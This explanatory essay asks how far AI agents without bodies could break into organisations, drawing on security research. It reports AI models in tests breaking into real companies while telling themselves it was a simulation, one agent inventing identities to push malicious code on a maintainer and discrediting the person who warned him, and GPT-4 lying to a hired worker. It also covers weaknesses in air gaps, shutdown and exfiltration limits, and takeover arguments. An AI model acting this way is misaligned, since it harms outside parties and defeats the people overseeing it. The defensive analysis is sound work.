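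That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found three break-ins by Claude models, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its September assessment.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models in most of the summer's cases got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

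The four Anthropic incidents began as exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public versions, and no person intervened between their actions. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

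| Claude model | What it got into | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Outside parties' systems, after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet assessed in depth |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
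| Mythos 5 | A security company's database, through a malicious package that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the three incidents Anthropic has described in detail, the models did not need to deceive anyone at the organisations they entered, so these intrusions count as software only. For example, the security company's scanner installed new packages automatically. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

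The targets were easy, though. The research model looked at thousands of systems, as a ransomware gang might, and got into one. OpenAI's case is better evidence of skill because its models had to find a new flaw just to get out.

Mythos 5 had more trouble with an ordinary sign-up form than with the security company. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which apparently required a phone number. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. It got past this only by finding a free email service that did not require one.

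In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything they saw was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

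In all four incidents, however, the models were trying to finish the exercise Anthropic had given them. Their methods were unintended, but Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the task. The incidents are therefore much better evidence of what an agent can do with an open connection than of whether one would attack somebody for its own purposes.

### An agent that tried to win over a maintainer

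In July 2026 an AI agent also tried to deceive real people to get malicious code into their software. It did so during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

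Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent tried to discredit him from a second fake account, according to SC Media, which cites Reuters. The maintainer refused the code.

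The attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor had used similar methods but spent more than two years earning their victim's trust, whereas the AISI agent acted over three days at most. Its failure is only weak evidence that agents are bad at this, because it was one hurried attempt on people who are used to checking strangers' code. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

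The agent also tried to get other people or their AI coding tools to run its code by sending those people messages and files, and it left hidden instructions for automated systems. If an AI assistant can approve or run something for its owner, an attacker may be able to bypass the owner. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

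AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But other agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in a test.

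### How well do agents do on simulated networks?

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long series of steps without human help. These tests give a fairer measure of how often agents succeed than accidental break-ins, for which nobody knows how many targets the models would have failed to enter.

| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
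| The Last Ones (small company network) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (company network with stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI explains that the networks in the first two ranges were undefended and that the agents started with access to them. Those results therefore cover moving through a network but not breaking into it. Zero Energy is harder because its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models found attack paths the institute had not put there. GPT-6 Astra might have matched its successor's 12 completed tests, but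 an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. That range covers only repeated attacks on this one network and does not indicate how many real networks the model could enter.

Conditions were also easier than in a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. But the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Access brokers charge about 14 times as much for an ordinary stolen account. An attacker who pays so little per attempt can afford many failures, provided they don't alert the target.

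So far, these abilities have not led to an obvious increase in break-ins. In late September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### What criminals have asked AI to do

Most people whose accounts Anthropic has banned for cyberattacks wanted a model's help with preparation. Anthropic shared data with Verizon on 793 malicious actors, who used AI for 837 recorded techniques for getting into a target. Phishing made up 44% of these techniques, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%.

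These percentages describe what attackers worked on with Claude, including code they may never have used, rather than successful break-ins. Verizon's own breach data show no sign that the help with phishing made it more successful. Phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Verizon notes that phishing's share has "barely moved" over the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write decent English without making their emails more successful.

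That is a reasonable reading, but phishing could cause many more breaches without its share of the total rising if AI made both phishing and software exploits more productive. The data also exclude frauds against individuals, where a fluent message may matter more.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The Chinese campaign was therefore unusual. It involved 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, but it differed from them in having software that chained the techniques together.

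Guru and colleagues rated 33% of actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and searches for user accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9%. Better detection may explain part of these changes, and the data cover only people who used Claude and got caught.

### Do people fall for AI-written messages and calls?

Controlled experiments provide better evidence than breach statistics about whether a model can deceive people, because the researchers know whether a human or an AI wrote each message. In several of these experiments, AI has matched or beaten humans at deceiving people.

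The longest conversations come from a study of romance scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with both a human operator and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. At the end, both asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human operators 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more. The size of the gap is very uncertain with so few people, but the result is evidence against the idea that only a human can build trust over time.

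Phishing emails have been tested more. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, has compared an AI agent with its human specialists since 2023. The agent's emails were 31% less effective than the specialists' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has an interest in making AI phishing look dangerous, but it had earlier reported that the humans did better.

Click rates for AI-written phishing emails vary widely with the audience and the message. In 2025, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested emails from popular chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. In an earlier experiment with 101 participants, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published in 2024, 54% clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails. Each group had only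 about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could have been from 35% to 72%. The experiment shows that personalised emails work much better than generic ones, but it was too small to show whether the AI or the experts wrote better ones.

Phone calls have had less testing, though they may matter more. In the simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median success rate for voice and text messages was 40% higher than for email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that held whole phone conversations by itself. The system called 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company, and about half gave away information they were supposed to protect, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. The secrets were invented, and people may guard their employer's real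 passwords more carefully. But voice models have improved since 2024, so the experiment may understate what a current system could do.

All these experiments involved quick requests that people could carry out where they sat. Such requests are enough for most of the remote deception in the breach record, where an employee opens a file or reads out a code, but not for an attacker who needs someone to go to a building.

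### Saboteurs hired over messaging apps

Human handlers have got strangers to do physical and even criminal work without meeting them. Russia has relied on this method in Europe since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, partly because European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers.

In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The organiser was Dylan Earl, a young man from the English Midlands who had dealt with the Russian mercenary group Wagner on Telegram. Earl found other people to start the fire and did not go to the warehouse himself, so his handlers were two steps away from it. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

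A network in Poland did work more like an intruder's. Its members, most of them Ukrainians, answered job offers on Telegram. They began with small tasks such as putting up posters and later installed hidden cameras beside railways that carried aid to Ukraine. A Polish court convicted 14 people in December 2023. Recruits who will install a camera by a railway for an anonymous employer might also leave a device in an office, though getting into an office is harder.

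Some cases involved more in-person contact than first appeared. A Ukrainian teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 had been promised €10,000 and a car. Lithuanian prosecutors say he and an accomplice agreed to the job at a secret meeting in Warsaw.

The number of such attacks has grown. In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. His count includes attacks by trained agents as well as hired amateurs, so it does not measure remote recruitment.

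These recruits mostly did crude work. Arson can succeed even if the recruit is careless, and a handler who loses one recruit can look for another. An intrusion takes more care, because the person has to reach the right machine and avoid notice afterwards. As with bribery, the failures are hard to count, because police seldom hear about people who ignored the messages or took the money and did nothing.

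### When the recruiter is an AI

The first well-known case of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

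Researchers did more of the work in GPT-4's TaskRabbit test than many retellings suggest. A researcher proposed using TaskRabbit, supplied an account and operated the web browser, since the model could not. GPT-4 wrote the messages and came up with the lie by itself. The test showed that a model could deceive a hired worker in a short exchange, but not that it could find and hire one unaided. The worker's job was also purely digital.

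AI agents now need less help with finding and booking people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them search for people and book them for errands in the physical world. A Wired reporter who signed up that month earned nothing, and most of the offers were publicity for AI start-ups, with people behind them. A large number of registered workers shows that people are willing in principle to take instructions from software, but not that agents are hiring many of them.

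An experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, went further. In April 2026 the company described how an agent called Luna had set up a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to work there. It thus recruited people for physical work that lasted longer than a single errand. But Andon Labs had rented the shop, provided the money and formally employed the staff, and the jobs were legal ones with a real company.

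Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent recruiting someone for sabotage or for a physical step in an intrusion. The evidence that one could is indirect. Agents can arrange legal work, and human handlers can arrange crimes using only messages and payments. A stranger also recruited the North Korean workers' host in Arizona through LinkedIn.

The case that AI agents can get people to help is strongest for jobs that look ordinary. Someone who thinks they are installing office equipment for a small company has no particular reason to ask who owns it, and would be closer to an unwitting courier than to a willing helper. Luna's applicants accepted more unusual circumstances than that.

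The inference is weaker for jobs the recruit knows to be criminal. Earl was drawn to Wagner and its cause, and the name gave him reason to believe the people on Telegram were serious. An AI could claim to represent Wagner, or anyone else, and a recruit who never meets the handler would have trouble checking. But the real handlers had an organisation with money to pay recruits and experience in judging which ones to trust. A misaligned agent would first have to get its own money, and Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number.

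## Which barriers would stop an attacker that has no body?

Barriers that require someone to carry a drive, touch a security key or appear in person would most hinder an agent that can act only through networks. The agent may still get past any of them by getting an authorised employee to do the physical part. Ordinary companies have few such barriers, so lacking a body would make little difference to an agent attacking them.

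### Why one figure cannot cover every target

Attackers tend to take the easiest route that works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, modelled attackers who avoid effort and tested the model on two million attack signatures. Developing an exploit takes a lot of work at the start, so these attackers put it off, and those who attack many targets at once prefer easy routes. The study is about software flaws, but a criminal choosing between a bribe and a phishing email faces a similar decision.

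Records of ordinary targets therefore overstate the need for human help. Records of hardened targets understate it, because attackers who find no remote route and have nobody to send usually give up.

A made-up example shows how misleading an average can be. Attackers break into 1,000 ordinary companies in a year. In 50 cases they bribe someone or send someone in, but only five of those 50 had no remote alternative. Ten other attackers target isolated facilities. Nine give up because of the air gap, and the tenth succeeds by recruiting an insider.

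The record then has 1,001 intrusions, 51 of which (about 5%) involved a bribe or a visit. That is ten times the share that needed such help at the ordinary companies (0.5%), but far below the share at the isolated facilities, where all ten attackers apparently needed it. More cases would not fix this, because attackers who gave up, like the nine here, would still be missing from the record. Any limit on what an agent without a body could do therefore has to be set separately for each kind of target.

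### A simple model of reach

One way to set such a limit is to list the routes into a target and sort them by the human step each one needs. If a route needs several, it goes under the one that is hardest to supply from a distance. The agent's reach is then

R = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

where s is the share of routes that need a given step and p is the chance that the agent can supply that step remotely. R is the chance that the agent could supply whatever human step a randomly chosen route needs. The model assumes that the agent has all the necessary technical skill, so p is 100% for routes that need only software.

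All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Human step the route needs | Chance the agent can supply it | Share of routes, ordinary company | Share of routes, isolated facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (software only) | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Remote deception | 80% | 30% | 8% |
| Willing helper | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Unwitting courier | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Deliberate presence | 5% | 2% | 30% |
| **Reach** | | **87%** | **32%** |

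The agent is the same in both columns. Only the mix of routes differs, and that alone cuts its reach from 87% to 32%.

At the ordinary company, an AI's reach depends little on whether it can recruit people. If the chance of getting a willing helper rose from 30% to 100%, reach would rise only from 87% to 91%. The chance of deceiving someone remotely matters more, because 30% of the routes require this.

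At the isolated facility, reach depends most on the chance of finding an unwitting courier. Raising that chance from 10% to 70% would raise reach from 20% to 44%. The chance depends more on how staff handle USB drives, which the facility can control, than on how clever the agent is.

The shares are harder to estimate than the chances, because nobody can list every route into a real organisation. For example, a forgotten modem at the isolated facility would turn some courier routes into software-only ones. If ten percentage points moved from courier to software-only, reach would rise from 32% to 38%.

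Reach also differs from the chance of a successful break-in, because the agent needs only one route that works. That chance depends on how much the routes tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a facility has four routes that each need an unwitting courier, and each has a 40% chance of working. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. But all four may depend on whether staff plug in outside drives without checking them. In that case the routes all work or all fail together, and the chance is still 40%.

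A well-known calculation about insiders has the same weakness. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo imagines an AI company that lets 50 employees read a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. Even if the company could be 98% sure of each employee, which Nevo doubts, the chance that all 50 stay loyal would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, leaving a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak.

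This assumes that each employee's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. But they have the same employer and went through the same vetting, and a grievance could spread among them. If their risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of a leak would be only 2%, though a leak would then involve everybody. The real figure is probably between 2% and 64%. Nevo's advice to give fewer people access is sensible anywhere in that range.

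### What RAND's list of attacks can show

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, contains the most detailed public list of ways to steal a model's weights. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts and describes 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories. Seven of the 38 involve unauthorised physical access, from planting a portable device to a military takeover. Another five use human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

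Together these make up 12 of the 38, or 32%. That doesn't mean a third of attacks need a body, because armed break-ins and social engineering each count once, though social engineering is vastly more common. The categories also don't match what an AI agent can and can't do without a body. An agent could offer a bribe or make a threat by message, while some of the eavesdropping that RAND lists under access to data and networks requires equipment near the target.

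The count also depends on how the list's compilers divide up the methods. In July 2026 RAND extended the work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 methods, of which nine are physical and seven are human intelligence. Together these make up 36% of the list, up from 32% in the earlier one. The share rose because the new list has separate entries for seduction, former employees and reading over someone's shoulder, among others, not because attackers had become more physical in two years. According to RAND, each entry is a single technique, and real campaigns usually chain several together.

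The change of subject from weights to insights matters more than the change in the count. Weights are an enormous file that a company can lock away, but an insight may fit into a short conversation or on one screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence the most serious threat to insights. At least one human intelligence method doesn't require a body, since an AI agent posing as a recruiter could try to draw an employee out in conversation by video call.

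RAND cautions that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced methods are. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but the specialists are among the few people in a position to know. The missing cases need not be mostly physical, since RAND's advanced methods also include large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks and much less about physical access, human intelligence and supply chains, where there is also the least evidence.

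RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The fourth is about 100 experienced people with a year and $10 million, and the fifth is about 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion. A purely digital agent does not fit anywhere on this scale, because it might do as much software work as the fourth class but could not walk into a lobby, which even the weakest attacker can do. A company's defenses against such an agent could therefore be far too weak against hacking but stronger than necessary against burglary.

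The third level requires two independent layers of security, the fourth requires four and the fifth requires eight. If the layers really were independent and each stopped half the attempts that reached it, eight layers would let through one attempt in 256. But if one administrator's account could switch off all eight, they would provide little more protection than the security on that account.

### What each barrier forces an attacker to do

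The table lists seven barriers by the human step each one forces on an attacker.

| Barrier | What a person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap with controlled media | Carry data across | Staff carry files anyway; forgotten connections |
| One-way network link | Carry data in the blocked direction | Harmful data can still go the permitted way |
| Hardware key that needs a touch | Touch the key | The owner may approve the wrong thing |
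| In-person identity check | Turn up and match the documents | A stand-in can turn up |
| Approval by two people | Agree, twice over | Both may rely on the same false information |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Carry out anything too big to send | Small secrets still fit |
| Physical shutdown | Stop the shutdown or restore the power | Copies may be running elsewhere |

A barrier works best when the physical action it requires is rare. An employee who touches a security key twenty times a day will probably touch it again without thinking, but an employee will want to know why a stranger is asking them to take a disk out of a vault.

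Air gaps have failed mainly because carrying drives across them was routine. Media controls make this less routine. Staff may use only the organisation's own drives, a separate machine scans each one, and drives that bring data in never take data out. Scanning can miss new malware, and people skip the rules when they are in a hurry. RAND's top security level would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, a restriction few businesses would accept.

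A one-way link is a physical connection with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can return. A power station can use one to send readings to head office without letting any commands in. A secret archive can use one in the opposite direction, to receive files without being able to send any. Malware can still get into the archive, and it may not need to report back. Stuxnet, for example, did its damage without instructions from outside. The usual problem at the power station is that someone eventually adds a second connection to adjust the equipment from home.

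Hardware keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords. Each key stores a secret that never leaves it, and signs a login only when someone touches it. Better designs also tie the signature to the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. RAND includes such keys from its second security level upward. But a touch proves only that someone was present. Malware on the owner's computer can wait for a genuine login and then use the account. An attacker may also call the help desk and persuade staff to register a new key, which removes the need for the original.

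In-person checks would close that gap if the help desk insisted on seeing the employee. They would also stop an agent from getting a job under an invented identity, unless it had a human accomplice. An accomplice could pass the check and then let the agent do the work. The Maryland man who used his own passport to get jobs for someone in China would probably have passed an in-person check. Most organisations also check people only once, when they start.

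Requiring two people to approve something helps if they check it separately. RAND asks for approval by several people at its third security level and above, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require two people for any access to highly sensitive insights at the fourth and above. At Bybit, however, the approvers all relied on the same false display.

### How much can leave, and how fast

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the weights are so large. RAND estimates that the biggest models take up terabytes. Sending out 2 terabytes would take more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second, or 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at its fourth security level and above, so that an attacker who controls the software cannot remove it.

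The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and bound to do serious harm to legitimate use.

The disagreement probably depends on what the system is for. A research copy that a few people use could manage with a very low limit. A public service has to send a lot of text. Suppose it sends its users 100 billion words a day, which is about 600 gigabytes. If an agent could hide stolen data in just 1% of that, 2 terabytes would get out in about 11 months. That is slow enough to give the company a good chance of noticing, but it is not a wall. (It also assumes that the agent has accomplices among the users to collect the pieces.)

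The limit does not protect small secrets. Ten pages describing a new training method take up about 30 kilobytes, which an attacker could send out in three seconds even at the slowest of these rates.

### Why pulling the plug is harder than it sounds

A person at the power switch can turn off a computer whatever software it runs. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch would stop one. Companies are instead trying layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

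An automatic shutdown is faster than a person, which matters if an agent can do serious damage in minutes. But it is software, so an agent with enough access might be able to tamper with it. A person who can cut the power by hand is a sensible backup, provided they know which machines to turn off and are allowed to do so without asking first.

Timing matters even more than method. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways governments could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of specialised AI tools to fight it. The first two would do enormous damage to everybody else, far more than turning off one data centre before any copies of the AI had left it.

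### When the agent starts inside

Stronger entry barriers would not stop an AI agent that works for its developer on the developer's own computers, because the company has already given it an insider's access. Depending on the job, that access may include source code, research notes and the machines that train the next model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues briefly discuss part of this problem. They warn that coding assistants and other internal AI tools may reveal restricted information to employees not authorized to see it, and at their fourth level they would ban AI coding assistants that do not run locally. Their categories for expert comments include one for a misaligned AI that takes data out, but none of their 44 attack methods has that name.

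What matters now is what can leave, and that depends on what the agent wants to do:

- **Copy itself elsewhere.** The weights have to leave, and they need suitable computers at the other end. A limit on outgoing data is a serious obstacle.
- **Leak a technique.** A few pages have to leave. The limit hardly matters, so the company has to restrict what the agent can read.
- **Get help from outside.** One message may be enough.
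- **Sabotage work inside the company.** Nothing has to leave, and only checks on the work itself would catch it.

Isolating the machines that hold the weights would make the first case a physical problem again, because somebody would have to carry out a drive. But RAND assumes that developers want to offer their models online, which limits how far they can isolate those machines. Even RAND's top security level exempts models in public use from complete isolation. In 2024 RAND considered that level unachievable for the time being and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

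Another option is to limit what each agent can see. An agent that fixes bugs in one program does not need the notes on every other project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this approach compartmentalisation and consider it the central principle for protecting insights. They concede that strict divisions hinder researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas. The divisions would hinder an AI doing the same research just as much.

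Nevo's calculation about 50 employees also needs changing here. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and those copies are much more alike than any 50 people. If one copy is inclined to steal the weights in a certain situation, the others probably are too, so together they are closer to one large risk than to thousands of small ones. For the same reason, approval by two copies of the same model is not really approval by two parties.

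### Will the lack of a body go on mattering?

RAND returned to the physical limits of AI in 2025, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity by nuclear war, engineered diseases or the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer, its lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things:

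1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to carry on without people to support it.

A body would help with the second and fourth. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report concludes that an AI in the disease scenario would need human help or generally capable robots to act physically. The report adds that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. Vermeer's team thought extinction would be very hard to cause but could not rule it out.

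Causing extinction is much harder than breaking into a computer system. An agent that copies a database does not have to keep the power stations running afterwards, because the victim does that. The fourth requirement therefore offers no protection against intrusions, and the second offers protection only where the agent cannot find someone to help.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that helpers would not be hard to find. He calculates that, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains the first one with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He then asks readers to imagine that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would be worried, and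 knowing they couldn't come here would not reassure us much.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could earn money by research or trading and recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers. Those people could rent property and servers in their own names, so the AIs could run on machines that nobody else had an obvious reason to turn off. Karnofsky accepts that the risk of being unplugged would hinder the AIs, but doubts that it would stop a large population of them. He assumes that a great many AIs work together against humans, but his argument does not depend on their being cleverer than people.

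The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, similarly argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and "simply hire people". Its complaint that RAND overlooked hired help is only partly fair, since the RAND report names human assistance as an alternative to robots. The group also thinks RAND set the bar too high, because taking control requires far less than killing everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered.

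Both sides accept that an AI would need people or robots for physical work, but they disagree about how easily it could get them. Getting the money to pay for them is easier, at least for a skilled thief, as North Korea's hackers have shown. There is some evidence that AI can deceive and hire people, but none yet of an AI recruiting someone for a crime like this.

Karnofsky's large numbers help an attacker less against a single guarded site than across many possible targets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of the staff an agent approaches agree to help and 5% report it. The agent then has a one-in-six chance of finding a helper before someone reports it and the site goes on alert. Running a million copies does not improve those odds. But if any site will do, the agent can try a hundred and expect to find a helper before being reported at about 17 of them. It also risks less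 each time than a human recruiter, since it would lose an account rather than go to jail.

An attacker with no body is more likely to succeed if the jobs it gives people look innocent, because people seldom report an ordinary errand. Such jobs help less at a hardened site, where a delivery driver gets no further than the gate.

Robots could eventually make human helpers less important. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and argues that existing good practice for securing machines could reduce the danger if people apply it properly. A robot that an attacker sends to a guarded building would have to get past the same guards as a hired person, but an agent might be able to take over a cleaning robot already inside if that robot had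 a network connection.
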